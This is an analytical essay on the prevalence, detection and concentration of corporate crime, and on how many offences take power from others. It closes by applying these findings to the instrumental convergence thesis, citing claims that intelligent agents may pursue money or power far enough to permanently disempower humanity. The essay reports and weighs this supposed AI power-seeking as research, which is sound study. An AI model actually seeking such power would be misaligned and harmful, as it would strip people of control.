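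Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week* reports that the three companies' internal files showed an average of 128 confirmed cases each in 2017, or about one every three days. Eighteen of the 128 were bribery and 16 were accounting fraud. The other 94 included environmental violations, abuses of workers' rights and problems with suppliers. None of the three companies appeared that year in the criminal, SEC or securities lawsuit records, and they averaged two entries each in Violation Tracker, so the internal count was 64 times as high as the public one.

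Soltes also compared a case every three days with one every 1,586 days in the public data, a ratio of more than 500. But the two numbers describe different companies. The three in the study had about 96,000 employees on average. They had a public violation about every six months, so the 1,586-day figure must come from a much broader group. The ratio of 64 is fairer because it compares the same companies in the same year.

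To see whether the three companies were typical, Soltes used data from NAVEX, which runs whistleblower hotlines for thousands of firms. These firms received 1.4 reports per 100 employees. About 18.5% of the reports concerned corporate misconduct, and investigators confirmed half of all reports. At these rates, a company with 96,000 employees would have 124 confirmed cases a year, which is close to 128, but a company with 1,000 employees would have only one or two. The rate of twice a week therefore applies to giant companies, and it covers all kinds of misconduct. Bribery and accounting fraud together came to about one case every 11 days.

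These counts are probably too low as well, since employees do not report everything they see. In an article that BusinessDay reprinted, Soltes wrote that the violations leaders hear about are probably only a small share of the total, and that these three companies had some of the strongest controls.

### Misconduct by employees and by the company

The 128 cases at each company come to one for every 750 employees, so lawbreaking was far from universal among employees. In many of the cases, employees may have acted against the company's wishes.

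This difference often doesn't affect liability under American law. A corporation can be criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, so a salesperson's bribe can be the company's crime even if company policy forbids it. But the difference matters a great deal for understanding how gain-seeking agents behave. If a salesperson bribes an official to meet a quota, and the company finds out and fires the salesperson, the company's controls have worked, though late. If senior managers approve the bribe because the contract is worth more than the likely fine, the company itself has chosen to break the law. Soltes's totals do not separate the two cases.

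*Foreign Bribery* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2017) provides better evidence about the company's own motives. It covers all 143 public companies that faced American enforcement for foreign bribery between 1978 and May 2013. The average project won with a bribe was worth an estimated 2.35% of the company's market value after subtracting the bribe and the expected penalties. Companies that got caught still roughly broke even, unless they also faced charges of financial fraud. Penalties would have to be 8.3 times as high for a company to expect a loss on the average bribe. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that companies bribe to win profitable projects, and that managers are not simply serving themselves at the shareholders' expense.

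Securities fraud, by contrast, often harms the company itself. Dyck and colleagues treat it as a cost of separating ownership from control, because managers who own little of a company may break the law to enrich themselves even at the company's expense. They use an earlier estimate that a company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud is discovered. The 10% figure therefore includes many cases in which managers harmed their own company, and it is weaker evidence than the bribery results of what a corporation will do to outsiders for gain.

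### Complaints, tips and suspicious transactions

For ordinary crime, the US government does not rely only on police records. Each year it interviews about 160,000 people, which brings in crimes that nobody reported. There is no such survey for corporate crime. Lund and Sarin (2021), in *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, looked for substitutes that depend less on what prosecutors choose to pursue. They used three sources:

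- reports that banks must file about suspicious transactions, limited to those in which the suspect was an insider such as an employee or director
- consumers' complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency
- whistleblowers' tips to the SEC

All three generally rose during the 2010s, and Lund and Sarin concluded that corporate crime had probably risen too. But people may instead have become more willing to report it. Whistleblowers can earn 10% to 30% of a large recovery, and news of multimillion-dollar awards encourages others. Banks filed many more reports after the Patriot Act, the 2001 antiterrorism law, even though their own duties had not changed.

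Lund and Sarin answered that greater awareness of the complaints system should have raised every kind of complaint, while complaints about mortgages fell after mid-2016. The bank reports also began rising at different times at different agencies. These are reasonable arguments against a single cause, but publicity can affect one product or one bank at a time. For example, complaints about Wells Fargo credit cards nearly doubled in late 2016. Lund and Sarin cite this as a sign that complaints track real misconduct, but the bank's employees had been opening fake accounts for years, and complaints rose just after the scandal made national news.

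Even a perfect count of complaints would not give a detection rate. The consumer agency does not check whether complaints have merit, and only 17% ended with the company offering some relief. An employee who stole from a bank would presumably also appear among the insider reports, even though the bank was the victim. The sources do not measure the overall crime rate, as Lund and Sarin themselves say, and are best used as a warning that something may be changing.

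They also found a steep increase in repeat offending among the public companies that federal prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. Some of that increase may arise because the period starts in 2001. A company prosecuted in 2002 had only one earlier year in which a previous case could be counted, while a company prosecuted in 2017 had 16.

### How unequal detection changes concentration

If every violation were equally likely to come to light, the worst firms' share of the recorded violations would, on average, match their share of the actual ones. When detection differs between firms, the recorded share can be badly wrong in either direction. Here are two imaginary industries with 100 firms each:

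| Firms | Actual violations per firm | Detection rate | Recorded violations per firm | Share of actual violations | Share of recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 1: 10 closely watched firms | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10% | 53% |
| Industry 1: 90 other firms | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 90% | 47% |
| Industry 2: 10 firms that hide violations well | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 53% | 10% |
| Industry 2: 90 other firms | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 47% | 90% |

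Suppose all firms in one industry behave identically, but inspectors watch a tenth of them more closely, so that tenth has more than half of the recorded violations. In a second industry, a tenth of the firms commit more than half of the violations, but the recorded violations are spread evenly across firms. Someone who had only the records would wrongly conclude that lawbreaking is concentrated in the first industry and not in the second.

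The Andersen data suggest that more fraud goes undetected at small companies than at large ones, probably because lawyers prefer to sue companies that can afford a big settlement. In the two years after Enron, among companies with auditors other than Andersen, lawsuits exposed securities fraud at about 2% of large companies and 0.5% of those with less than $750 million in assets, a fourfold difference. Among former Andersen clients, where companies of all sizes faced more scrutiny, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%, so the rate for large companies was only two and a half times as high.

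This pattern did not hold for restatements and SEC cases, where the estimated detection rate was slightly higher at small companies. Whether unequal detection exaggerates large companies' share of recorded violations therefore depends on who detects them. Routine inspections, like those of Dutch chemical firms, reduce the problem.

### Bribery and pollution

The detection rate for securities fraud depends on conditions specific to that offense. Auditors check a public company's accounts every year. When the company's share price drops sharply, lawyers search its past statements for something false, and investors who have lost money are willing to sue.

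Foreign bribery is hard to detect because both sides gain from the deal and, as Lund and Sarin point out, there may be no victim to report it. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that a company that pays bribes has a 6.4% chance of facing enforcement. At that rate, the 143 companies caught would imply that more than 2,200 had paid bribes, compared with about 430 if the rate were one-third.

This estimate is much less secure than the Andersen one, because it comes from a model that flags companies resembling those already caught. Still, the model flagged 80% of the offenders in recent cases that Karpoff and colleagues had held back to test it. It also implied that 22.9% of listed companies with foreign sales had run a bribery program during at least one five-year period between 1978 and 2010. The meaning of the 6.4% is unclear. The paper gives it as the chance that a bribing company faces enforcement,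 but a summary by Karpoff and colleagues calls it the chance of getting caught "in any given year". A yearly risk of 6.4% would add up to 28% over five years, which is not far from one-third.

Pollution leaves physical traces, so agencies can measure it without waiting for a tip. *Building Better Compliance*, a published response to Lund and Sarin, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency once inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities for compliance with three important rules. About 35% were breaking the hazardous waste rule, and slightly more than 60% were breaking the water pollution rule. Factories that discharge waste into water must also report their own violations, and as many as 75% of the major ones report at least one in a single year. That figure can't be tripled to allow for undetected violations, because the result would be 225% of factories.

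## Whether chance, size, industry or inspection explains the clustering

In nearly every sample of companies, a few have many more recorded violations than the rest. These few may be unusually willing to break the law, but a company can also have more violations on record because of bad luck, its very large size, a hazardous industry or frequent inspections. The published figures on two groups of firms are detailed enough to test these other explanations: the 477 manufacturers in Clinard and Yeager's survey of 1975 and 1976, and the 567 Dutch chemical firms that Kluin and colleagues followed over 15 years. They explain much of the clustering in both groups, but not all of it.

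### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that every firm runs the same risk of a violation, and that one violation does not affect the chance of another. Some firms will still end up with more than others. The *Poisson distribution* gives the spread to expect. If firms average λ violations each, the share of firms with exactly *k* violations is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

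where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

The manufacturers had 1,451 cases, or 3.04 each. For firms with no cases the formula reduces to $e^{-3.04}$, which is 4.8%, or 23 firms. The other expected numbers follow in the same way:

| Cases in two years | Firms expected by chance | Actual firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 177 |
| 1 | 69 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 | 63 |
| 3 | 107 | 35 |
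| 4 | 81 | 19 |
| 5 | 49 | 13 |
| 6 to 20 | 42 | 58 |
| 21 or more | 0 | 12 |

Chance is a very poor explanation for this record. If cases had fallen on the 477 firms at random, 5% of the firms would have had no cases, but 37% had none. The odds against even one firm having 21 or more cases would have been more than 100 million to one, and 12 firms had that many.

However, 17.4% of firms had five or more cases, close to the 19% expected by chance. This cut-off hides clustering that is obvious in the full table, because far fewer firms than expected had exactly five cases, and that shortage happens to offset the surplus of firms with more. With a cut-off of six, the observed share is 15% and the expected share is 9%.

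Chance explains some of the clustering. If all 477 firms had run the same risk, the 38 unluckiest would still have had about 18% of the cases, more than twice their share of the firms. In fact, the 38 firms with the most cases had about half.

A quicker test for the Dutch chemical firms is to compare the variance in their violations (the average squared distance from the mean) with the mean. The two would be about equal if chance alone explained the differences between firms, because the counts would then follow a Poisson distribution. The firms averaged 19.54 violations with a standard deviation of 18.22, which gives a variance of 332, or 17 times the mean. If chance alone were responsible, about 19 out of 20 firms would have had between 11 and 28 violations, but 35 firms had none and 63 had more than 40.

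Based on the table, the variance for the manufacturers is at least nine times the mean. This ratio tends to grow with the mean, so it can't show on its own which group of firms is more unequal. After subtracting the variation due to chance, the standard deviation is about 90% of the mean for the chemical firms and at least 165% for the manufacturers, so the manufacturers are more unequal relative to their mean.

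### Size

Clinard and Yeager divided the manufacturers into three classes by annual sales. Those with $300–499 million averaged 0.9 cases, those with $500–999 million averaged 2.1, and those with $1 billion or more averaged 5.1. Giving each firm the average risk of its class, and leaving the rest to chance, brings the prediction somewhat closer to the record:

| | Firms with no cases | Firms with ten or more | Share of cases held by the worst 38 |
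|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk for every firm | 5% | Fewer than 1 | 18% |
| Same risk within each size class | 16% | 7 | 23% |
| Actual record | 37% | 38 | About half |

Three size classes are too few to show the full effect of size, because the top class ran from $1 billion to more than $45 billion. The whole sample of 582 corporations had about 1.6 cases per $1 billion of annual sales. At that rate, a company with $45 billion in sales would have about 70 cases, more than the 62 of the worst offender. Size could therefore explain much of the top end of the list.

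Size is less able to explain the companies that had no cases. If risk rose in proportion to sales, the sample could include 232 such companies only if nearly every company had sales at the very bottom of its size class, which is impossible given the average sales of $1.7 billion. Some companies must therefore have had better records than their size would suggest, and others worse. Working out how much of the clustering size explains would require both the sales and the number of cases for each firm.

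Company size also predicted offending in a 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Pusch and Holtfreter, which Kluin and colleagues summarize. It did so both by itself and after controlling for other factors. Financial strain predicted offending only with such controls, while a company's ethical climate predicted it in the comparisons without them.

In Clinard and Yeager's study, the largest companies had no more cases relative to sales than the smaller ones, so a link between company size and number of cases does not show that large firms are more inclined to break the law.

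The Dutch register has no data on sales or employees. The nearest substitute for these measures of size is the amount of dangerous material a firm is allowed to hold, and it made only a modest difference. About a third (32%) of the firms allowed to hold the larger amounts were in the two trajectory groups with the fewest violations per inspection, compared with 40% of the others. Kluin and colleagues point out that a firm's violations may also rise over time because it is expanding, even if it works just as carefully as before. That may be true of some of the 36 firms that seemed to get steadily worse.

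### Industry

Researchers disagree about which industries are the worst. Clinard and Yeager named oil, vehicles and drugs, and Kluin and colleagues collected the rankings of several other studies:

- Simpson (1986), who studied antitrust violations over 55 years, found chemicals, oil, steel and vehicles considerably worse than aircraft.
- Simpson and Koper (1992) used the same companies and found that those in oil and vehicles were the most likely to reoffend.
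- Baucus and Near (1991) studied Fortune 500 companies and found more offending in food, wood, oil refining and transport.
- Harte (2011), who looked at Fortune 500 companies with more than one conviction, found the most convictions in transport, communications and utilities.
- Alalehto (2010) found the most convictions in Sweden among manufacturers, followed by energy suppliers.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies counted different things and included different companies. Clinard and Yeager counted product recalls, which put vehicle and drug companies near the top of their list, but a study of antitrust cases does not include recalls. They also left out transport, communications and utility companies, so the industries that lead Harte's list could not have appeared on theirs. An industry can also have the most convictions simply because it has the most companies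 in the sample.

Oil comes up most often, which may mean that the industry is more prone to violations. But two of the studies used the same companies, and Clinard and Yeager's figure for oil depends heavily on the Coast Guard's excellent records of spills. Oil does not stand out in the Dutch data, where inspectors check every firm by the same method. Only one of the 15 petrochemical and refining firms was in either of the two groups that began with the most violations, compared with about a fifth of all the chemical firms. However, 15 firms are too few to rule out a higher rate of violations in the industry.

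Kluin and colleagues concluded that the type of chemical business did not predict a firm's trajectory group, but they seem to have used the wrong test. Analysis of variance compares averages, and they apparently applied it to the code numbers of the business categories, which have no meaningful average. In their published table, the groups do differ by type of business. Eighteen of the 25 power supply firms (72%) were in the two groups with the fewest violations per inspection, compared with 25 of the 124 wholesale and storage firms (20%). By a chi-squared test, which is designed for categories, differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000.

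Firms so close to another hazardous site that an accident could spread also tended to have more violations. Only 19% of them were in the two groups with the fewest violations, compared with 41% of the rest. The law gives these firms extra duties, so they have more rules to break, and their processes may be more complex.

Even so, the differences between industries are small next to those between firms. The wholesale and storage firms averaged 24 violations each and all the others 18, a gap of six, while the standard deviation across all firms was 18. Manufacturers within the same industry varied just as much. The 28 oil refiners averaged 10.3 cases, yet six had none. If all 28 had faced the same risk, each would have had about a one in 30,000 chance of having none. One of the 19 vehicle companies had none, while four had 21 or more.

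Excluding the oil, vehicle and drug companies leaves 413 manufacturers with an average of 1.9 cases each. If those cases were spread by chance, 15% of the firms would have none, but 41% had none. Differences between industries therefore do not account for most of the clustering among these firms.

### Inspection

A firm that inspectors visit more often will tend to have more violations on record even if it behaves no worse. Clinard and Yeager could not test for this because they had records of enforcement actions but not of inspections that found nothing, whereas the Dutch register includes both.

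The 63 chemical firms with more than 40 violations had 33.6% of all the violations. The study is inconsistent about their share of inspections, which is 19.5% in the text but 12.0% in a bar chart.

The chart is almost certainly wrong. All six percentages in its inspections column match the shares of *firms* implied by another table in the study. That table puts 68 of the 567 firms (12.0%) in the top category, apparently because it includes those with exactly 40 violations. A rough calculation also supports the text. If those 68 firms had the usual number of violations per inspection for their trajectory groups, they would have needed about a fifth of all inspections to reach their totals.

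The choice between the two figures changes the conclusion a good deal. With 19.5%, the worst firms compare with the others like this:

| | 63 worst firms | 504 other firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per firm | 18.5 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
| Violations per inspection | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Violations per firm | 59 | 15 | 4.0 |

The worst firms had four times as many violations because inspectors came about twice as often and found about twice as much each time. With the 12.0% figure, the number of visits would hardly have differed, and nearly the whole gap would have come from what inspectors found. Kluin and colleagues concluded correctly that extra attention does not wholly explain the record of the worst firms, though extra attention does explain roughly half of it.

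Some of the extra visits probably resulted from bad behavior, since inspectors return to firms where they have found problems. Others had nothing to do with behavior, because some firms came under the rules late or left early.

The variance of 332 leads to a similar conclusion. Starting from pure chance, each row of this table adds one more source of variation:

| What differs between firms | Variance | Variance divided by mean |
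|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 20 | 1 |
| Chance and the number of inspections | 161 | 8 |
| The same, with violations arriving in batches | 221 | 11 |
| Actual record | 332 | 17 |

The second row assumes that every firm averaged 1.85 violations per inspection, but that some had many more inspections than others, as they really did. This alone produces almost half of the actual variance.

The third row allows for variation in the number of violations found per inspection. About 44% of inspections found no violations, while one found 37. One neglected safety system might well produce several violations at once, so even identical firms could have very different results.

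The remaining third or so of the variance arises because inspections of the same firm tended to have similar results, and because the worse firms had more inspections. In the third row, all the variation between inspections also counts as luck, although some of it must come from real differences between firms, so a third is a cautious estimate of how much those differences matter.

Inspection looks even less important when firms are sorted by the path of their violations per inspection instead of by their totals. The 33 firms that started with the highest rate had an average of 8.6 inspections each, against 10.5 for all firms. Yet inspectors found 5.0 violations per visit at those 33 firms, about seven times as many as at firms in the two lowest groups. A large gap in that rate was bound to appear, because the model used it to sort the firms. But the model did not sort them by number of inspections,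 so the worst group could easily have been the most inspected.

### Lasting differences between firms

Either of Simpson's explanations for repeat offending could account for uneven totals, even after allowing for chance, size, industry and inspection. Firms may differ in lasting ways, or each violation may make the next one more likely, and both processes can produce exactly the same totals. In their 2026 review, Kluin and colleagues note that one violation could lead to another if managers who see regulation as overzealous or unfair break more rules out of defiance.

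Comparing a firm with its own past helps to show whether one violation leads to another or whether some companies are persistently worse than others. If one violation led to another, the companies in Simpson and Schell's study of workplace safety should have got worse after being caught, but their violations fell. Those with bad records still tended to do worse than their competitors, which fits lasting differences between companies much better.

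A fall in violations the year after a company is caught is weaker evidence than it may seem that getting caught reforms companies. Companies are most likely to be caught in an unusually bad year, and the following year will usually be closer to normal whatever the inspectors do.

These differences last, but they are not permanent. Kluin's 2014 study of 15 Dutch chemical firms suggested that firms stayed in the same category of offender from 1999 to 2011, but the later study of 567 firms found many that changed category. Kluin and colleagues cite an older argument by Ayres and Braithwaite that the same company can calculate whether to break the law in one period and be merely incompetent in another.

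The kinds of rules a firm breaks may offer a clue to the cause. According to Kluin and colleagues, a firm that keeps breaking one type of rule may lack the expertise to follow it, while one that breaks many types more likely has a problem with its culture or structure. Only the second kind of firm resembles the habitual lawbreaker that people imagine when they see a long list of violations. Most studies cover too few types of offense to distinguish the two.

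### Companies compared with people

Crime is also highly concentrated among individuals. Among boys born in Philadelphia in 1945, 6% accounted for 52% of the group's contacts with the police. Across 15 studies of whole populations, the most active 10% of people committed about 66% of the crimes. Corporate violations look less concentrated by this measure. The worst 9.6% of Dutch shipping companies had 49% of the violations in their industry, and the worst 11.1% of chemical firms had 34% of those in theirs.

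The main reason is that most people have no recorded offenses at all, while most of these firms have at least one. Leaving out everyone with a clean record makes the two much more alike:

| Offenders | Worst offenders, as a share of all offenders | Their share of offenses |
|---|---|---|
| People (27 studies) | 10% | 41% |
| People (27 studies) | 20% | 58% |
| Philadelphia boys | 18% | 52% |
| American manufacturers, 1975–1976 | 13% | About half |
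| Dutch shipping companies | 15% | 49% |
| British environmental offenders | 18% | 50% |
| Dutch chemical firms | 12% | 34% |

Apart from those of the chemical firms, violations are about as clustered among companies as offences are among people. This clustering therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to corporations.

Lawbreaking could cluster among companies for quite different reasons than it does among people. One person has about as much time to break the law as another, but the largest company in Clinard and Yeager's survey had about 150 times the sales of the smallest. Size must therefore explain more of the clustering among companies than among people.

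### A few frauds with most of the money

Counting offenses ignores how much they vary in size. *Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) measured this variation in 1,173 cases from 2005 to 2021 in which companies corrected accounts that had overstated their profits, probably on purpose. The largest 20% of the misstatements made up 92% of the total amount misstated.

The sizes followed a *power law*, a pattern in which very large values are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. Above a certain size, the share of misstatements larger than *x* falls in proportion to

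$$x^{-0.65}$$

The fitted curve implies that about 22% of the misstatements above any large threshold were also more than ten times that threshold. The share would be 10% for the wealth of Americans or the populations of cities, where the curve's exponent is typically about −1. Cheynel and colleagues divided each misstatement by the company's assets before fitting the curve, so the pattern is not just a result of large companies having larger accounts.

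One explanation is a slippery slope, in which a manager who doesn't know whether the company's monitors work starts with a small fraud. If nobody notices, the manager becomes more confident that the monitors are ineffective and commits a larger one. Most detected frauds are still small, but those that go undetected for a long time can become enormous. The data fit this account, though they include only detected frauds, and small ones are presumably easier to miss.

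In this model, closer monitoring can increase fraud, because a manager who goes unpunished despite frequent checks learns sooner that the monitor is useless. Ignoring very small frauds but punishing larger ones steeply can prevent the worst cases.

The study measures the size of each misstatement, not how many each company had, so it does not show that a few companies are habitual offenders.

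## How many offences take power from other people

The surveys count an oil spill, a false label and a price-fixing agreement as one violation each, although only the price-fixing takes a choice away from anyone. Offences like price-fixing matter most to the question of whether agents that seek gain disempower others. They make up about one in seven violations in Clinard and Yeager's data, and most of them were offences against unions.

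### By-products, deception and control

None of the surveys sorts violations by whether they take power from people, so the division used here is a new one. It depends on how the firm gains:

- *Harm as a by-product.* A factory that dumps waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and would save just as much if nobody lived downstream. Unsafe workplaces and most faulty products also belong here.
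- *Gain by deception.* The firm profits because someone believes something false, as in accounting fraud or mislabeling.
- *Control over others.* The firm profits because other people lose some of their ability to refuse, compete, organize or enforce the rules. Examples are cartels and monopolies, bribes to officials, illegal political money, the suppression of unions and the obstruction of regulators.

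Offences that take power from people are not necessarily the most harmful. A family that drinks polluted water may suffer far more than a cartel's customers. But the polluter does not benefit from the family's loss of power, whereas a cartel works only if its customers have nowhere else to go. For example, makers of brand-name drugs have paid competitors to keep cheaper generic versions off the market. According to Good Jobs First, Gilead agreed in 2024 to pay more than $246 million to settle claims that it had made such a deal over its HIV medicines.

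Many offences are hard to classify. Fraud interferes with people's decisions too, but a cheated investor can usually sell or sue once the truth comes out, so it seems better to treat ordinary fraud as deception. Lying to a regulator is closer to control, because the regulator's job is to correct the firm. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to give false readings during emissions tests, which deceived buyers, polluted the air and defeated the government's main way of checking emissions. Opioid makers are also hard to classify, because they promoted their painkillers recklessly and addiction weakens a person's ability to refuse them.

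How a bribe is classified depends on who takes it. A payment to an official buys a public decision, while a kickback to another company's purchasing agent mostly cheats that company. Job discrimination shuts people out of work, but it does not fit any of the three kinds well.

Controlling offences also vary greatly in how much power they take. A cartel in cardboard boxes, for example, limits its customers' choices when they buy boxes but leaves them free to do almost everything else.

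### Sorting Clinard and Yeager's violations

Clinard and Yeager classed 83% of the actions against the 582 corporations under manufacturing (that is, products), the environment or labor. In each of these three categories, about a quarter of the corporations had at least one case, compared with 6% for financial violations and 11% for unfair trade.

These headings cut across the three kinds. "Labor" covers both unguarded machines and threats against union members, and "trade" covers false advertising as well as price-fixing. But the survey also divided its 1,860 violations into much narrower categories, which makes it possible to sort them again:

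| Kind | What it includes | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Pollution, unsafe workplaces, faulty or contaminated products | 1,059 | 57% |
| Deception | Mislabeling, false advertising, false reports, and financial violations other than illegal payments | 243 | 13% |
| Control | Unfair labor practices (190), antitrust (64), illegal payments (14) | 268 | 14% |
| Possible obstruction | Refusing to produce information, disobeying orders | 68 | 4% |
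| Not sorted | Discrimination, missing plans, late paperwork, unclear cases | 222 | 12% |

The 68 cases of possible obstruction are uncertain because the category for refusing information also included poor record-keeping. Counting them all as control would raise control's share from 14% to 18%.

Offences against unions make up 71% of the controlling violations. The largest group, with 68, involved threatening, coercing or bribing employees over union activity. Another 46 were economic punishments, such as firing or suspending a union supporter. In 41 cases the company acted against the union itself, for instance by refusing to bargain. These numbers are probably too low, because the survey left out complaints settled before any formal order, and most complaints to the National Labor Relations Board, which handles such cases, ended that way.

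Seventy-one corporations (12%) had at least one unfair labor practice. When firms with antitrust cases or illegal payments are included, between 12% and 24% of the corporations had a controlling violation on record within the two years. This is a range because the tables do not show how far the groups overlap. Without the unfair labor practices, the range is 8% to 12%. Both ranges are well below the 60% of corporations with a case of any kind, but such violations were not rare for so short a period.

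Offenses that take power from other people also make up a larger share of the more serious cases. Labor and trade cases were 19% of all cases but 36% of those ranked serious or moderate. Part of the difference comes from the ranking rules, which did not allow any antitrust case to be ranked minor, and part comes from discrimination cases, which are also in the labor group.

Cartels and bribes make up 4% of the recorded violations, but their true share is probably higher because they are harder to detect than oil spills or the firing of a union member.

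### Antitrust and illegal payments

Price-fixing was the most common antitrust offence, with 27 violations by 26 corporations. Only three violations were for monopolization. Clinard and Yeager thought antitrust law had historically failed to stop firms in many industries from gaining market power, and they saw no sign that price-fixing was declining.

The courts treated price-fixing as a real crime, at least by the standards of the time. Of the 16 executives who went to prison, 14 had taken part in a single conspiracy to fix the price of folding cartons. Eleven of those 14 served an average of nine days.

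Their chapter on illegal payments covers kickbacks, payoffs to foreign officials and illegal political contributions. The Watergate investigations exposed many of these. In 1973 and 1974, courts fined or imprisoned 21 corporate executives for illegal campaign contributions. An SEC campaign to make companies disclose questionable payments had uncovered at least $1 billion in such payments by 1978, much of it from large industrial corporations. Many companies had falsified their records to hide where the money came from, and some kept slush funds outside their normal accounts.

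The survey includes only 14 violations for illegal payments, by 12 corporations. One reason is that bribing a foreign official did not break American law until the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, a year after the survey period ended. Before that, a company broke the law only if it hid the payment or failed to disclose it. Some violations that look like deception in the table, such as false accounting entries, may therefore have concealed attempts to buy influence.

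### Serious crimes and large penalties

Ross's survey of the 1970s covered five crimes, with a very different balance. Bribery, illegal political contributions and criminal antitrust violations are mostly about control, while fraud and tax evasion are about deception. The survey left out by-product harms. It counted 117 offenders among 1,043 corporations over about ten years, so at most 11% were found to have committed a controlling crime, and fewer if any of the 117 had committed only fraud or tax evasion. Some of the bribery was commercial, such as the rebates that brewers and distillers gave to retailers, and took little power from anyone.

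So officials caught at most 11% of large companies in crimes of this kind. The share that committed them could be higher, and the 11% doesn't count the suppression of unions.

Penalties give another view. Good Jobs First grouped related cases in its Violation Tracker database into scandals, and the ten largest account for $504 billion:

| Scandal | Penalties ($ billion) | Main kind |
|---|---|---|
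| Toxic securities | 148.4 | Deception |
| Mortgage abuses | 84.1 | Deception |
| Opioid crisis | 70.9 | Unclear |
| Price-fixing | 43.6 | Control |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill | 35.9 | By-product |
| Emissions cheating | 32.4 | Deception |
| Sanctions violations | 25.6 | Unclear |
| Pharmaceutical hazards | 23.4 | By-product |
| Improper drug marketing | 20.7 | Deception |
| Foreign bribery | 19.5 | Control |

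Price-fixing and foreign bribery together come to $63 billion, or 12.5%, while deception accounts for 57%. Emissions cheating and the opioid cases are hard to classify. Counting emissions cheating as control would raise control's share from 12.5% to 19%, and adding the opioid cases would raise it to 33%.

Penalties are a poor measure of how much power a firm took from other people. Cartel victims can sue for three times their losses, which inflates the price-fixing total, and the toxic securities total is so large mainly because investors lost so much. The database's nine offense groups also don't include one for offenses against unions, which were the most common controlling offenses in Clinard and Yeager's survey.

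### Whether frequent offenders also seek control

If firms that pollute or mislabel their products were also the ones that fix prices and bribe officials, a long record of minor violations would be a warning of something worse. The 38 manufacturers with ten or more cases allow a rough test:

| Firms with at least one violation | The 38 firms with ten or more cases | The other 439 manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
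| Labor | 20 (53%) | 92 (21%) |
| Unfair trade | 14 (37%) | 46 (10%) |
| Financial | 10 (26%) | 19 (4%) |

The frequent offenders were more than three times as likely as other manufacturers to have a trade violation. Size could explain much of this difference, because a company with many product lines has more rivals to collude with. The largest manufacturers averaged nearly six times as many cases as the smallest, so a threefold difference in one type of violation is not surprising.

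The industries do not show a consistent link either. The 17 drug companies had 134 cases between them, none of them trade or financial. If trade cases had risen in proportion to other cases, these companies would have had about six. Paper and wood companies had an ordinary number of cases, 3.4 per firm, but ten of the 63 trade cases against manufacturers, probably because of the folding-carton conspiracy.

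Another approach is to measure how varied each industry's violations were, using a diversity index. Pick two of an industry's violations at random. The more varied the violations, the more likely the two are to be of different types. Dividing that probability by the highest value it could have gives a number between 0 and 1:

$$D = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^2\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of types that occur in the industry, and *p*ᵢ is the share of its violations that belong to type *i*. The values below come from applying this formula to Clinard and Yeager's counts of violations by industry.

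Oil refiners had 287 violations across the six main types, but 229 of them were environmental. Two of these violations picked at random would differ in type 35% of the time, compared with 83% if all six types were equally common, so the index is 0.42 (35% divided by 83%). Makers of metal products had only 28 violations, but these were spread fairly evenly over five types, which gives an index of 0.95. Clothing makers scored 0.94 from four violations.

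The index describes industries rather than firms, and it can't be used to judge how common controlling offenses are. Only two of the metal products companies' 28 violations were trade cases. The oil refiners had one of the lowest scores but ten trade cases, about four times as many per firm.

The best evidence that corporate offenders tend to commit various types of offense, as most individual criminals do, comes from Baucus and Near's study of Fortune 500 companies from 1974 to 1983. Of the 33 long-term studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed, it was the only one to analyze types of offense separately. Mostly the same conditions predicted every type, which the reviewers took as some support for this view.

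This is weak support for a link between controlling offences and other kinds. The few exceptions in Baucus and Near's results concerned antitrust, the main controlling offence in their data. Even if the same conditions encourage two kinds of offence, different firms may commit them. For example, large size could make one company more likely to fix prices and another more likely to sell a dangerous product.

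Minor and serious offenses can have different causes, even within one area of law. Simpson's 1986 antitrust study found that higher value added by manufacturers, her measure of an industry's profitability, was associated with more trivial violations but fewer serious ones. McKendall and Wagner found that serious and minor environmental violations also had different predictors. A company's record of late reports and small spills is therefore weak evidence about whether it would join a cartel or bribe a minister.

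### Power that firms take legally

A firm can also take power from people without breaking any law. The foreign payoffs of the early 1970s influenced officials just as much as they would have after Congress banned them. Some market power is also legal. Clinard and Yeager noted that a few firms controlled most of the output in about two-thirds of manufacturing industries. Companies in such an industry can keep prices high by watching and matching what the others charge. Customers may then have as little choice as under a cartel, but without an agreement there may be nothing to prosecute.

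Corporations can also weaken their regulators by lawful means. Clinard and Yeager described companies that used their political influence to block legislation or limit what agencies could enforce. They also reported that large corporations frequently threatened to close their operations or leave a state if officials demanded remedies the companies considered too expensive. Such a threat can stop a state from enforcing its own laws, which leaves no enforcement action for a survey to count.

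## What the rates imply about acquisitive agents in general

Officials have caught only a minority of large corporations in grave offenses, and most recorded violations take no power from anyone. Corporations are *acquisitive agents*, meaning they act to gain resources for their goals. Their record therefore seems to be evidence against the fear that a capable machine with goals of its own would by default take power from people. How strong this evidence is depends on what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts and on what "by default" means.

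### From useful goals to catastrophic ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in 2012. Some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and Bostrom inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into two claims and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe needs:

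- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or power, would help agents with many different goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

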